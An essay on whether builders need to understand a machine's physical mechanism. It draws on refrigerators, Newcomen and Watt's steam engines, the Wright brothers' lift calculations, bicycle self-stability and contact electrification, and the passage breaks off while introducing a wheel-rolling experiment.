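# Is understanding the physical mechanism necessary for building technology that works?

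## What does it mean to understand how a machine works?

People have often built engines, aircraft, drugs and electronic devices that worked without being able to explain them in full. Nobody designs an airliner from the physics of its particles. The question of how much builders must understand about a machine's physical workings concerns historians of technology, engineers, physicists and philosophers of science. It matters in practice when people depend on devices, or lately on AI systems, that nobody can explain completely.

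Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "understand". A person may know how to use a machine, how its parts fit together, or how the laws of physics explain what those parts do, and may know one of these without the others. The domestic refrigerator is a familiar example. Its *mechanism*, meaning its parts and how they interact to make it work, is fairly simple, but people can understand it at several levels.

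### From the dial to the molecules

The shallowest knowledge of a refrigerator is knowing that a higher number on the dial makes the milk colder, which anyone can learn by trying a few settings and checking a thermometer. This is a *black-box method*, which means finding what works by changing inputs and watching outputs, without using knowledge of the inside. It is good enough for keeping milk cold, but it leaves room for mistakes. Someone who comes home with warm shopping may turn the dial to maximum to cool it faster. In a simple refrigerator, the dial only sets the temperature at which the motor switches off, so the food cools no faster and the lettuce freezes overnight.

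An engineer can go further by measuring. The usual measure of efficiency is the coefficient of performance:

COP = heat removed from the cabinet ÷ electrical energy used

If one unit of electrical energy moves one and a half units of heat out of the cabinet, the coefficient is 1.5. An engineer can use a table of coefficients, measured at many combinations of room and cabinet temperature, to choose a motor or predict an electricity bill. The table is an *empirical rule*, a measured regularity that designers use without deriving it from deeper theory. It is reliable only within its *tested range*, the conditions under which somebody has tried the machine or the model. Past success is weaker evidence outside that range, so a table measured in kitchens between 16 and 32 °C is little help for an unheated garage in January.

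A refrigerator moves a fluid, the refrigerant, round a closed loop of tubing. The compressor squeezes the refrigerant vapour, which makes it hot. In the coil at the back, the vapour gives up heat to the kitchen and turns to liquid. The liquid then passes through a very narrow tube, which lowers its pressure so that it boils inside the walls of the cabinet, taking heat from the food. The vapour then returns to the compressor. Someone who knows this has a *mechanistic model*, meaning that its parts stand for real parts of the system and one can check them separately, for example with a pressure gauge or a thermometer. Writers on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, call this a "gears-level model".

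The cycle answers questions that the table does not. Leaving the door open cannot cool the kitchen, because the coil at the back returns all the heat to the room, along with the heat from the motor. There is also a ceiling on efficiency, which follows from the laws of thermodynamics:

COP ≤ T_cold ÷ (T_hot − T_cold)

With the boiling fluid at 253 K (−20 °C) and the coil at 313 K (40 °C), no refrigerator of any design can remove more than about 4.2 joules of heat per joule of work. Measurements on existing models could never establish this limit on their own.

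But to choose a compressor, a designer also needs to know the properties of the refrigerant. Most new household refrigerators in Europe use isobutane. It boils at about −12 °C at ordinary air pressure, and at −20 °C if the compressor keeps the pressure near 0.7 bar. It condenses at 40 °C under a little more than 5 bar, which cheap tubing can withstand. It is also flammable. Quantum physics explains why isobutane boils at these temperatures. Its molecules attract one another weakly through the correlated motion of their electrons, and the strength of that attraction largely determines the boiling point.

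A model of the refrigerator in terms of those molecules and electrons would be a *low-level model*, which describes parts much smaller than the machine's own components. At the extreme, such a model describes particles and fundamental forces. *Reductive modelling* is the attempt to predict or explain a machine's behaviour by deriving it from a low-level model.

The vocabulary changes at each step down, from dials to valves to boiling points to electrons. A vocabulary suited to describing the system at one scale is a *level of description*. People seldom know all the levels. The refrigerator firm buys its compressors based on a data sheet, and the compressor firm buys steel by its grade. Data sheets and grades are *abstractions*, simplified descriptions that let a builder use a component without knowing how it works inside.

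### What the knowledge is for

The level of understanding someone needs depends on what they want to do. Building another refrigerator of the same kind takes very little theory. A factory with good drawings can make thousands, and most of the assembly workers don't need to know why the refrigerant boils.

Repair requires more understanding. A refrigerator that stays warm while its motor runs may have a leak, a blocked tube or a dead fan. A technician tells these apart by knowing how each part affects the pressure and temperature of the next, and doesn't need to know about electrons. *Scientific understanding across disciplines* (de Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of nine disciplines, reports that in engineering generally, how complete an account of a mechanism must be depends on the task. To explain a breakdown, engineers describe the faulty component in detail and the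 rest in outline.

Improving a design is a different task. Someone without a theory can thicken the insulation, measure again and keep the change if the bill falls, but redesigning the cycle that way is harder. According to de Regt and colleagues, a successful explanation for redesign identifies the components that make up the mechanism's operation and separates them from factors that merely influence it. They add that a good explanation of a failure should include information about how to change the design to prevent it from recurring.

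Knowing how a machine works can help its owner anticipate problems when using it in new conditions. Many combined fridge-freezers have only one thermostat, in the refrigerator compartment. In a cold garage that compartment stays cold by itself, so the motor hardly ever starts and the food in the freezer thaws. An owner who knows where the thermostat is can work this out in advance, but one who knows only that the appliance has worked for ten years has no reason to expect it.

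Judging whether a machine is safe can require understanding it at a level of detail that no other aim requires. From the 1930s, refrigerators used chlorofluorocarbons, which were neither flammable nor toxic in household use, unlike several of the fluids they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere would split chlorine from these molecules, and the chlorine would destroy ozone. This danger came from the chemistry of the refrigerant and had nothing to do with the refrigerator's compression cycle or efficiency. In other cases, assessing safety requires breadth more than depth. De Regt and colleagues note that accident models covering a whole system and its interactions are the most useful for making it safer, while models that follow a single chain of causes are better suited to assigning blame.

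Whether builders needed to understand something depends on what they were trying to do and what level of understanding is meant. For example, an engineer may know enough to build a machine but not enough to assure others that it will work.

### Three claims under one name

A related confusion surrounds the word "reductionism", which people use for three separate claims.

One is about what things are made of. A refrigerator consists entirely of its parts, and those parts consist entirely of atoms. Hardly any engineer or scientist would dispute this.

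Another claim is that the behaviour of the parts, together with their arrangement, explains everything the whole does. This is more debatable. Fifty grams of isobutane contain about 5 × 10²³ molecules. A complete record of their movements would account for the cold in this particular cabinet, but a reader might still miss that ammonia in a suitably redesigned loop would cool the food in the same way, which is more useful to know for many purposes.

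The last claim is advice about method, that one should model wholes from their parts. This can be bad advice even if the other two claims are true, because modelling takes time and computing power. Whether anyone can model a machine from fundamental physics at all is a separate question. A person can believe that a compressor consists entirely of atoms and still sensibly choose one from a catalogue. An engineer's failure to derive a compressor's behaviour from atomic physics does not show that it contains anything besides atoms. Arguments about physics and engineering go wrong when they infer the advice about method, which must be justified case by case, from the claim about composition, which is nearly certain.

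### Understanding as an ability

In a 2017 book, De Regt argues that understanding something requires the ability to use knowledge as well as having it. On his account, scientists understand a phenomenon when they have an explanation of it that fits the evidence, does not contradict itself, and rests on a theory that is *intelligible* to them. He considers a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations.

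A refrigeration engineer who has mastered thermodynamics passes this test easily. If the kitchen is about to get ten degrees hotter, the engineer sees at once that the coil will have to run hotter, the compressor will have to push against a higher pressure, and the electricity bill will rise. A student who can only put numbers into the formula may know the same theory and fail. Intelligibility in this sense depends on the people as well as the theory, and it can differ between scientific communities. This is one of several possible tests. De Regt and colleagues treat it as sufficient for intelligibility but not necessary, and the philosopher Mieke Boon has argued for something broader, the ability to use a theory in reasoning to solve relevant problems.

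In *Technological Understanding*, de Jong and De Haro (2026), two philosophers at the University of Amsterdam, extend the account to machines. They describe a technological artefact as having a physical structure X, which produces a physical phenomenon P, which achieves a direct aim a. The direct aim serves an ultimate aim A outside the artefact. In a refrigerator, X would be the loop of tubing, the compressor and the insulated box; P is the flow of heat out of the box; a is holding the inside at about 4 °C; and A is keeping food from spoiling. On this view, technological understanding is of the ultimate aim, and people have it if they can realise that aim by using an artefact, which includes designing one.

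The account has a precondition, intelligibility, which is modelled on de Regt's test. An artefact is intelligible to a person in a given context if that person can recognise the characteristic consequences of its operations without performing them. De Jong and De Haro give the example of a radiologist who can foresee how different settings of a magnetic resonance scanner will change the image. The same scanner is a black box to most patients. Designers need to foresee something else, namely how a change in the structure would change the phenomenon and therefore the fulfilment of the aim.

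In a follow-up paper, *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (2026), the same two philosophers turn this into a way to test people's understanding by asking them what would happen if things were different. A designer should be able to answer questions about changes inside the artefact, and an operator should be able to answer questions about changes in its surroundings. An innovator should be able to judge whether the artefact suits a given purpose.

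The problem with the main criterion is that success alone seems to satisfy it. De Jong and De Haro write that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding. They also hold that technology always builds at some point on a scientific understanding of phenomena, though this understanding may be mundane or implicit. If so, working technology requires understanding by definition, regardless of what we find when we examine actual machines. Stuart, in *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding*, objects more generally to accounts that equate practical understanding with ability. Seeing is an ability, but a person with perfect eyesight does not understand more because of it than someone with slightly weaker eyes. Stuart would count only skills, which people learn through practice and use with some control.

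The precondition of intelligibility only partly answers the objection. It requires foresight as well as results, and foresight can be tested, but someone may foresee perfectly well what the dial will do without knowing there is a compressor. To ask whether builders need to understand a mechanism, we have to separate knowledge of the mechanism from the ability to achieve the aim, because if they are the same thing, the question is settled by definition.

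### How little users know

Users often think they understand how a machine works but cannot explain it. In *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, the psychologist Waytz (2017) gives the example of a refrigerator. If you asked a hundred people in the street whether they understand how one works, most would say yes, but if you asked them for a step-by-step explanation, you would probably hear silence or stammering.

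That is a guess about passers-by, but experiments support it. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil coined the phrase "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their study. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items such as zips and can openers. For four of the items, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation, answered a question that only someone who knew the mechanism could get right, read an expert's explanation, and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell once they had tried to explain. People overrated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

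It is less clear what the fall in ratings measures. People asked "how does this work?" may take the question to be about how to use the device, which they can answer, and rate themselves on that. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone trying to pair a phone with a wireless speaker, who wants instructions and has no interest in radio waves. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers the ratings, so part of the fall may be a general loss of confidence.

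Drawings give stronger evidence of how well people understand a machine. In 2006 Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, gave people an incomplete sketch of a bicycle and asked them to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame. She then asked them to choose the correct position of each from four pictures, so that poor drawing skills would not be mistaken for misunderstanding. Lawson counted only mistakes that would stop the bicycle from working: a frame that joined the two wheels and made steering impossible, pedals that could not drive the chain, or a chain that did not link the pedals to the back wheel. Most people who got the chain wrong ran it round both wheels, so it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered.

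| Group | People | At least one error in drawing | At least one error in choosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about how a bicycle works | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cycling experts | 68 | 9% | 13% |
| Non-experts with a real bicycle in view | 58 | 16% | 12% |

The hint about function did not help. Errors rose, and Lawson attributed most of the rise to the make-up of the second group. Even among the participants who rarely or never cycled, 97 per cent had learned to ride.

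The experiments tested users rather than builders, so they don't show that technology in general is made without understanding. Somebody had put the chain in the right place on every bicycle those users had ridden. Good design lets people ride without knowing how a bicycle works, so their ignorance doesn't show how much its builders knew. The test also measured what people could produce from memory, while a builder can consult the object itself, drawings, gauges and colleagues. With a real bicycle to look at, Lawson's non-experts did about as well as the experts.

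People who build machines may also have a shallow understanding of how they work. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, reports recent views that scientists' understanding may not be much less coarse than laypeople's. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists, too, overestimate how deeply they understand things. Knowledge of a machine can also be uneven. Bicycle makers had known for generations where the chain goes, but physicists in the 1970s were still arguing about why a moving bicycle stays upright. We therefore need evidence about the builders of a particular machine to determine what they knew and at which level.

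## Have machines worked before anyone could explain them?

The steam engine is the usual example of a machine that came before its theory. Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712, and James Watt patented his main improvement to it in 1769. The French engineer Sadi Carnot did not publish the first general theory of heat engines until 1824, and the laws of thermodynamics took their modern form around 1850. John Lienhard writes in the University of Houston's *Is Thermodynamics a Science?* that the science arose because people felt a need to explain engines they already had.

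Newcomen and Watt didn't have thermodynamics, but they knew some of the other sciences that bear on a steam engine. Aircraft, bicycles and static electricity also appear on lists of things that worked before anyone could explain them. What the builders didn't know differed in each case.

### Steam

The weight of the air drove Newcomen's engine, and steam was used only to create a vacuum. A piston hung from one end of a rocking beam and the pump rods from the other. The rods were heavier, so they pulled the piston up while steam at about atmospheric pressure filled the cylinder beneath it. A jet of cold water then condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the atmosphere pushed the piston down, lifting the rods and their load of water. On a piston 21 inches across, air at 14.7 pounds per square inch would push with a force of about 5,000 pounds if the vacuum were perfect.

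Probably nobody would have designed Newcomen's steam engine without knowing that air exerts pressure, which was a fairly recent discovery. Evangelista Torricelli made the first barometer in the 1640s, and in the 1650s Otto von Guericke pumped the air out of two metal hemispheres and showed that teams of horses could not pull them apart. In 1690 Denis Papin described a small cylinder in which condensing steam let the atmosphere push down a piston. Crawford (2018), who writes about the history of progress, accepts that the steam engine did not depend on thermodynamics, but argues that its invention required some understanding of atmospheric pressure. He also repeats a story that the physicist Robert Hooke advised Newcomen by letter in 1703 to drive the piston by vacuum alone. This is doubtful, because Hooke died that March and nobody has produced the letters. The timing still suggests a connection,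 because people had boiled water for thousands of years but the engine appeared within seventy years of the barometer.

Early steam engine builders had no theory of heat. In the University of Houston's *Mysterious Heat*, Lienhard writes that someone looking at an early engine would have noticed a piston, a rocking beam and flowing steam, while the fire burned out of sight. Most builders had worked on waterwheels, and the engine looked to them like another machine that ran on pressure and flow.

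Watt was an exception. Newcomen's engine wasted most of its coal because the cold jet chilled the cylinder as well as the steam. At the next stroke, much of the fresh steam condensed on the cold metal until the cylinder was hot again. Using less cold water didn't solve the problem, because water at 150 °F still gives off vapour at nearly 4 pounds per square inch, which pushes back on the piston and cancels about a quarter of the atmosphere's pressure. Watt wanted to keep the cylinder as hot as the steam but cool the steam below 100 °F, where its pressure is only about 1 pound per square inch. He achieved both by adding a separate condenser, a second vessel that he kept cold. When a valve opened, steam rushed from the cylinder into the condenser and turned to water, which a pump removed along with any air.

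Writers still disagree about whether Watt owed this idea to his friend Joseph Black, who taught chemistry in Glasgow. Black had found that water absorbs a great deal of heat as it turns to steam, without getting any hotter, and he called this latent heat. Crawford thinks the theory led directly to the condenser, and quotes Watt's own account. Watt had found that steam could heat about six times its own weight of well water to boiling point. He did not understand why, and mentioned it to Black, who explained latent heat to him.

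Watt's measurement was close to the modern figure for the latent heat of a pound of steam, about 970 British thermal units (BTU). If the well water was at 50 °F, each pound needed 162 BTU to reach boiling point at 212 °F, so six pounds needed about 970. By Watt's account, though, he made this measurement before he heard Black's theory of latent heat. Late in life, in an 1814 letter to the physicist David Brewster, he wrote that the theory had not suggested his improvements, although Black's knowledge and his way of reasoning and experimenting had helped a great deal.

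Watt had a reputation to protect, so his letter is not neutral evidence, but it is consistent with the engineering. To see the need for a condenser, he had to know that the cylinder was wasting steam and how cold the water had to be for a good vacuum, and he could measure both. Latent heat explained why condensing the steam took so much cold water. Black still helped as a scientist, though probably more with Watt's experimental method than with the particular idea.

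The best evidence that engineers can work without theory comes from the next generation, in Cornwall. The copper and tin mines there flooded easily, and their coal came by sea from Wales, so the owners were keen to save fuel. They judged an engine by its *duty*, the number of pounds of water it raised by one foot for each bushel of coal. From 1811 they paid for a monthly publication, *Lean's Engine Reporter*, which gave the duty, design and operating procedure of pumping engines in the county. *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution* (Nuvolari, 2001) gives duty figures from before and after the *Reporter* began. The efficiencies below are rough conversions that assume an 84-pound bushel and 14,000 BTU per pound of coal.

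| Engine | Duty (millions) | Rough efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen type, improved by John Smeaton, 1772 | 9.45 | 1% |
| Watt, early | 18 | 2% |
| Watt, fully developed | 26 | 3% |
| Cornish average, about 1821 | 28 | 3% |
| Cornish average, by 1844 | over 50 | over 5% |
| Cornish best, about 1821 | 47 | 5% |
| Cornish best, by 1844 | over 100 | over 10% |

Smeaton had nearly doubled the previous record for fuel efficiency by building a small model engine and varying one part at a time. The Cornish engineers raised the steam pressure and closed the inlet valve early in the stroke, so that the steam already in the cylinder expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. They also enlarged the boilers, stopped heat leaks and improved the pumps. Nuvolari, in *Data for engineering design*, argues that no theory of the time could account for the saving from high pressure and expansion.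 Engineers extrapolated from existing engines and made small changes, and published reports let them see which changes saved coal.

The existing theory led some people to the wrong answer. In 1838 an engineer named G. H. Palmer calculated from the caloric theory, which treated heat as an indestructible fluid, that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million. He concluded that the Cornish figures contradicted the laws of nature. The best engines had passed his limit in the early 1820s, according to those figures. Robert Armstrong, who defended Lancashire practice, called the Cornish figures "gross exaggerations" in 1839.

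Thermodynamics later explained what the Cornish engineers had found. The largest share of heat that any engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold ÷ T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. Steam at atmospheric pressure is at 373 K, so with a condenser at 311 K (100 °F) the limit is about 17 per cent. Steam at 50 pounds per square inch is at about 411 K, which raises the limit to 24 per cent, or a duty of roughly 220 million on the same coal. That is five times Palmer's ceiling. Carnot had also believed that an engine gives out as much heat as it takes in, as Lienhard points out, and yet he worked out correctly that the limit depends on the two temperatures.

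Crawford says that engineers need thermodynamics to optimise an engine but not to invent one. The Cornish record counts against the claim about optimising. By Nuvolari's account, most of the gains came between 1811 and 1846, before thermodynamics was in usable form, and the best Cornish engines reached almost four times the duty of Watt's. Crawford also gives an example of science that helped an engineer without requiring any theory of heat. Richard Trevithick, who pioneered high-pressure engines, asked the mathematician Davies Giddy how much power he would lose by letting used steam escape into the air instead of condensing it. Giddy answered at once that he would lose one atmosphere of pressure, however high the pressure in the boiler.

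### Flight

Wilbur and Orville Wright started with more theory than the Cornish engineers, and some of it was wrong. They calculated the lift of a wing from a formula that other experimenters already used:

L = k × S × V² × C

Here L is the lift in pounds, S the area of the wing in square feet and V the speed of the air in miles per hour. k is the pressure of a one-mile-an-hour wind on a flat plate facing it. C, the lift coefficient, is the ratio of a particular wing's lift at a particular angle to the force on such a plate of the same area. The usual value of k, 0.005, came from a table published in 1759 by Smeaton, who also improved the Newcomen engine. For C the Wrights used measurements by the German glider pioneer Otto Lilienthal.

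The Wright brothers' 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. The error could have been in k, the coefficient of air pressure, in C, the coefficient of lift, or in both. From the forces on their own gliders they worked out that k was nearer 0.0033 than the accepted 0.005. Their figure is close to the modern value, and it explained part of the shortfall. To check C, they built a wind tunnel in their bicycle shop, a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end, and tested some 200 model wings in it.

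Their balance, which they made from hacksaw blades and spoke wire, set the lift on a model wing against the force of the same wind on small flat plates. The wind speed and the value of k affected both sides equally, so they cancelled out, and the reading gave C directly. Lilienthal's numbers were roughly right for the wing he had tested, but the Wrights had applied them to a wing with a flatter curve and a different outline. They also found that a long, narrow wing lifts better than a short, broad one of the same area. The wings of the 1901 glider were 22 feet by 7, and those of the 1902 glider were 32 feet by 5. The new glider flew much as they had calculated.

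The correction to k was large enough to matter in 1903. With 510 square feet of wing, an airspeed of 31 miles per hour and a lift coefficient of 0.5, the formula gives about 810 pounds of lift with the new value of k and 1,225 with the old one. The powered aeroplane weighed about 750 pounds with its pilot, so a designer who trusted the old value could have made the wings much too small.

What the Wrights did not have was an account of why a curved wing produces this much lift. Martin Kutta in Germany published a calculation in 1902 and Nikolai Joukowski in Russia a general theorem in 1906, while Frederick Lanchester in England had arrived at similar ideas independently. The central quantity in their theory is *circulation*, written Γ. To find it, one adds up the speed of the air along a closed loop round the wing, counting motion one way round as positive and the other way as negative. It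 is zero if the air passes equally fast above and below, and grows as the upper stream gets faster relative to the lower. The lift on each metre of a long wing is then

L = ρ × V × Γ

where ρ is the density of the air. To find Γ for a given wing, Kutta assumed that the air leaves the sharp rear edge smoothly instead of whipping round it. Ludwig Prandtl's group in Göttingen had extended the theory to wings of realistic length by 1918, by which time factories had turned out well over 100,000 aircraft.

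People still argue about how to explain lift in words. One popular explanation, that air passing over the wing's curved top has farther to go and must speed up to meet the air from underneath, is false. Nothing makes the two streams meet again, and smoke in a wind tunnel shows the upper stream arriving first. The explanation also doesn't account for aeroplanes flying upside down. Two other explanations are true but incomplete. In one, the air moves faster over the top and therefore has lower pressure, in line with Bernoulli's principle, but this doesn't explain why the upper air is faster. In the other, the wing pushes air down and so the air pushes the wing up, in line with Newton's laws, but this doesn't explain how a wing pulls down the air above it.

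Lift is hard to explain because the pressure of the air and its motion determine each other everywhere round the wing at once. A computer can solve for both together, but an explanation in words has to start with one and leave it unexplained at first. Doug McLean, a retired Boeing aerodynamicist, centred his explanation on this two-way dependence in a 2012 textbook. Kutta's assumption is also hard to explain. The equations for a fluid with no friction allow any amount of circulation, so the theory needs the assumption to pick one, but the physical reason for it is the slight stickiness of air, which the theory leaves out. None of these disagreements is about how much lift a wing produces. Calculations of lift agree closely with measurement in ordinary flight, but they get less reliable near a stall, when the air breaks away from the upper surface.

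### Bicycles

How a rider balances a bicycle has been clear since 1869, when the engineer William Rankine explained that the rider steers towards the side on which it is falling, which brings the wheels back underneath. It is much harder to explain why a moving bicycle can balance with nobody on it. In *The stability of the bicycle*, published in Physics Today, David Jones noted that a riderless bicycle stays up for about 20 seconds if someone pushes it and lets go, and for about 2 seconds if it is standing still.

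Bicycle makers did not wait for an answer. According to Meijaard, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2007), in *Linearized dynamics equations for the balance and steer of a bicycle*, trial and error had produced a design by 1890 that has survived with essentially no modification. The theory followed within a decade. The French mathematician Emmanuel Carvallo and a Cambridge undergraduate, Francis Whipple, both published equations in 1899 which showed that some bicycles of the time could balance themselves within a range of speeds. Whipple treated the bicycle as four rigid parts, namely two wheels, a frame with a motionless rider, and a front fork with handlebars. In modern notation the equations for small movements are

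M q̈ + v C₁ q̇ + (g K₀ + v² K₂) q = 0

where q stands for the angles of lean and steer, q̇ and q̈ for how fast they change and accelerate, v for forward speed and g for gravity. M, C₁, K₀ and K₂ are small tables of numbers that one works out from 25 measurements of the bicycle, such as the masses of its parts and the tilt of the steering axis. The solutions grow or shrink in time as e^(λt), with four values of λ at each speed. If the real parts of all four are negative, any small wobble dies away and the bicycle rights itself.

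For most of a century, hardly anyone checked Whipple's equations carefully. Meijaard and colleagues found about 30 bicycle models general enough to show self-stability, and several had errors. In 2007 they could not name a standard journal article in English that they trusted to give the equations completely and correctly. They suggest that nobody had needed one, since bicycle designers worked by tinkering.

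Meanwhile two simple explanations had become popular. One was the gyroscopic effect, which makes the spinning front wheel of a leaning bicycle steer towards the lean. In 1910 the mathematician Felix Klein and the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld wrote that this effect was necessary for self-stability. The other was *trail*, the distance between the point where the steering axis would meet the ground and the point behind it where the front wheel touches the ground. Trail makes the wheel follow its pivot like the castor on a shopping trolley. Jones favoured this explanation after he cancelled the gyroscopic effect with an extra wheel spinning backwards and found that he could still, barely, ride with no hands.

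Kooijman, Meijaard and colleagues (2011), in *A Bicycle Can Be Self-Stable Without Gyroscopic or Caster Effects*, tested both ideas by building a bicycle with neither effect. It looked like a folding scooter, with small wheels and discs above them that spun the opposite way to cancel the gyroscopic effect. The front wheel touched the ground 4 millimetres ahead of the steering axis, so the trail was slightly negative. They calculated that the bicycle would balance itself above 2.3 metres per second, about the speed of a slow jog. When they pushed it off, it coasted upright until it had slowed to about 2 metres per second, and when they hit it sideways at higher speed, it wobbled and recovered. They also found sign errors in Klein and Sommerfeld's calculation.

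Kooijman and colleagues can partly explain why their machine steers into a fall. The weight on its front assembly sits lower than the weight on the frame, and ahead of the steering axis. A low weight topples faster than a high one, just as a pencil standing on end falls faster than a broomstick, so the front tips over first and turns the wheel towards the fall. But the bicycle also has to steer by the right amount at the right time, and they found "no simple physical explanation" to match the condition on λ. Every simple rule they tried as a guarantee of stability failed on some design. Some bicycles with spinning wheels and positive trail are unstable at every speed, while at least one that steers with its back wheel is stable in theory. In all the ordinary bicycles and motorcycles they knew of, gyroscopic effects take self-stability away at high speed.

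The experiment shows that neither effect is necessary for stability, although both help in many bicycles, and changing only the trail can make a stable one unstable. A later mathematical paper, *Localizing EP sets in dissipative systems and the self-stability of bicycles* (2018), still described the experimental bicycle's stability as lacking a theoretical explanation, even though the bicycle's designers had used Whipple's equations to find the design.

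### Static electricity

A balloon rubbed on a jumper will stick to a wall. Physicists call the charging of two materials by touching or rubbing *contact electrification* or *triboelectricity*, and it may be the oldest electrical observation. Greek tradition credits it to Thales of Miletus, around 585 BC. Photocopiers use it to charge their toner, which they rub against carrier beads. Olson and Marks (2025), in *Is Triboelectricity Confusing, Confused or Complex?*, mention that it is also used to separate granular waste for recycling and to refine wheat bran. They also cite an estimate that static electricity causes at least two major fires or explosions a day in the world's manufacturing plants.

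Designers of equipment that charges materials by contact have relied on empirical rules. In 1757 the Swedish physicist Johan Carl Wilcke arranged materials in a list, now known as a *triboelectric series*, so that each charged positively when it touched anything below it. Glass came near the top and sulphur lower down. If a single property of each material determined how it charged, it should always be possible to rank materials this way. But different laboratories got different lists, and some experimenters found loops in which A charged positively against B, B against C, and C against A. Two pieces of the same material also charged each other, although neither should outrank the other. For most insulators, researchers could not agree on whether electrons, ions or scraps of material carried the charge, or on what made it move from one surface to the other.

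In *Spontaneous ordering of identical materials into a triboelectric series* (*Nature*, 2025), Sobarzo, Pertl and colleagues looked for order among identical samples, where there should have been none. They cut eight samples from one slab of silicone rubber and pressed every possible pair together five times, removing all charge before testing each pair. At first the results looked random and contained loops. They repeated the whole set with the same samples on the following days, and by the fifth round the samples formed a perfect series.

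Repeated contact was the cause. In a separate test, the team pressed some fresh samples against others 100 times and then paired them with samples that had never touched anything. The used sample charged negatively in all 24 pairs. The researchers proposed that each sample has a potential φ and that the charge passing between two samples depends on the difference in φ. In their model, each contact moves a sample's φ towards a final value, at a rate specific to that sample. Two samples can therefore swap rank, and an experimenter who measures one pair before the swap and another after it will see a loop. To test this, the team controlled how often each of eight new samples had been in contact and got them to rank in alphabetical order at the first attempt. The chance of a random ranking being alphabetical is at most 1 in 40,320.

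This explained the disorder but not the charging. The team compared fresh and used surfaces with several instruments and detected no chemical difference. The only change they found was that contact had made the surface slightly smoother at the nanometre scale, which suggests a mechanical cause. Two candidates are the breaking of chemical bonds under strain and *flexoelectricity*, in which uneven bending of a material separates its charges. The team could not distinguish between them from the data, and limited its conjecture to polymers.

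Whether an oxide such as glass or alumina charges positively or negatively on contact seems to depend on carbon compounds that settle on it from the air. Grosjean, Ostermann and colleagues (2026), in *Adventitious carbon breaks symmetry in oxide contact electrification*, used sound waves to levitate a half-millimetre ball of silica and let it bounce on a silica plate. The ball charged positively in some pairs and negatively in others. Baking either the ball or the plate drove off its carbon and pushed it towards negative charge. The effect faded over about ten hours, roughly the time the carbon took to return. When the two materials were different oxides, baking the one that normally charged positively reversed the result in every pair. Many researchers had attributed the charging to adsorbed water, but water returns to the surface almost immediately, and the baked surfaces charged in the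 opposite direction to what the usual water theory would suggest. Why carbon should matter at the molecular level is still unknown.

Physicists disagree about how bad this situation is. *Multiple charge carrier species as a possible cause for triboelectric cycles* (2026) concedes that "we understand little about it" and proposes that loops could arise if more than one kind of charge carrier is involved. Olson and Marks think the subject is complex but not mysterious. They argue that all the serious models combine ordinary electrostatics with the known mechanics of rough surfaces, and that flexoelectricity, which researchers applied to the subject only in 2019, fills many of the remaining gaps. They suspect the question would be settled by now if someone had discovered flexoelectricity a century earlier.

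Olson and Marks may well be right that no new physics is necessary. But an engineer can't use a list of known effects to predict which way two surfaces will charge without also knowing which effect dominates. Olson and Marks blame much of the confusion on experiments that failed to control key conditions, and the two *Nature* studies each identified one such condition.

### Which cases support which claim

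The examples have to be sorted by date as well as by machine, because a machine with no theory to explain it in one decade may have a good one later.

In some of these cases, nobody had a working theory of the effect. Cornish engineers had no sound explanation of why high-pressure steam saved coal, and bicycle makers before 1899 had none of why their machines stayed up without a rider. Contact electrification also lacked a working theory for most of its history. These cases support the claim that people can build a machine, and improve it a great deal, without a theory of why it works. They don't support the stronger claim that builders can know nothing about the mechanism. Cornish engineers knew what every valve and pump rod did, and lacked only the physics of heat. Because the cases come from a list of famous successes, they also don't show how often building without a theory fails, only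 that it can succeed.

Newcomen, Watt and the Wrights had partial theories. Newcomen's engine relied on air pressure, which scientists had investigated in the previous century, and the Wrights had a lift formula of the right form with a wrong number in it. The theory of contact electrification is probably at a similar stage now. The evidence suggests that builders needed some correct knowledge about what they were designing and could find the rest by measurement. It is misleading to cite the steam engine as proof that technology owes nothing to science, because that counts only thermodynamics as science and ignores the earlier research on air pressure, including work with the barometer.

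Modern wings and bicycles have good equations but no simple explanation that everyone accepts. They are poor evidence that technology can do without theory, since aerodynamicists use theory every day and Kooijman and colleagues used it to design their strange bicycle. These cases show that people can predict what a machine will do without being able to explain briefly why. De Regt considers a theory intelligible if scientists can see its consequences without exact calculation. By that test, the self-stability of bicycles is still not fully intelligible even to the people who have the correct equations. This gap in understanding is real, but it differs from the one the Cornish engineers faced, and headline writers who announce that nobody knows why aeroplanes fly tend to confuse the two.

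## Can trial and selection improve a machine that nobody understands?

The Cornish engineers left good records of what their engines did, but very little about what each engineer understood. Historians can therefore show that the engines improved without a sound theory of heat, but they can't rule out that some engineers had useful, unrecorded ideas about why. Psychologists have tried to settle the question by measuring both performance and understanding. Teams in Lille, Lyon and Gothenburg have each run a version of the same experiment, in which people take turns trying to make a wheel roll faster, and have drawn different conclusions.

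The experiment bears on a dispute about how good tools develop. According to the *cultural niche hypothesis*, which the anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich set out in 2011, people copy what has worked, sometimes change it, and keep the changes that help. Over many generations, this can produce something as refined as a hunting bow, even if its makers cannot explain most of its features. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, instead emphasize *technical reasoning*, a largely wordless ability to work out what objects will do from their physical properties and apply that knowledge to new objects.

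### The physics of the wheel

The wheel has four spokes and a thin axle that rests on two sloping rails. Each spoke carries a sliding weight with 12 possible positions, so the wheel has 12⁴ = 20,736 possible settings.

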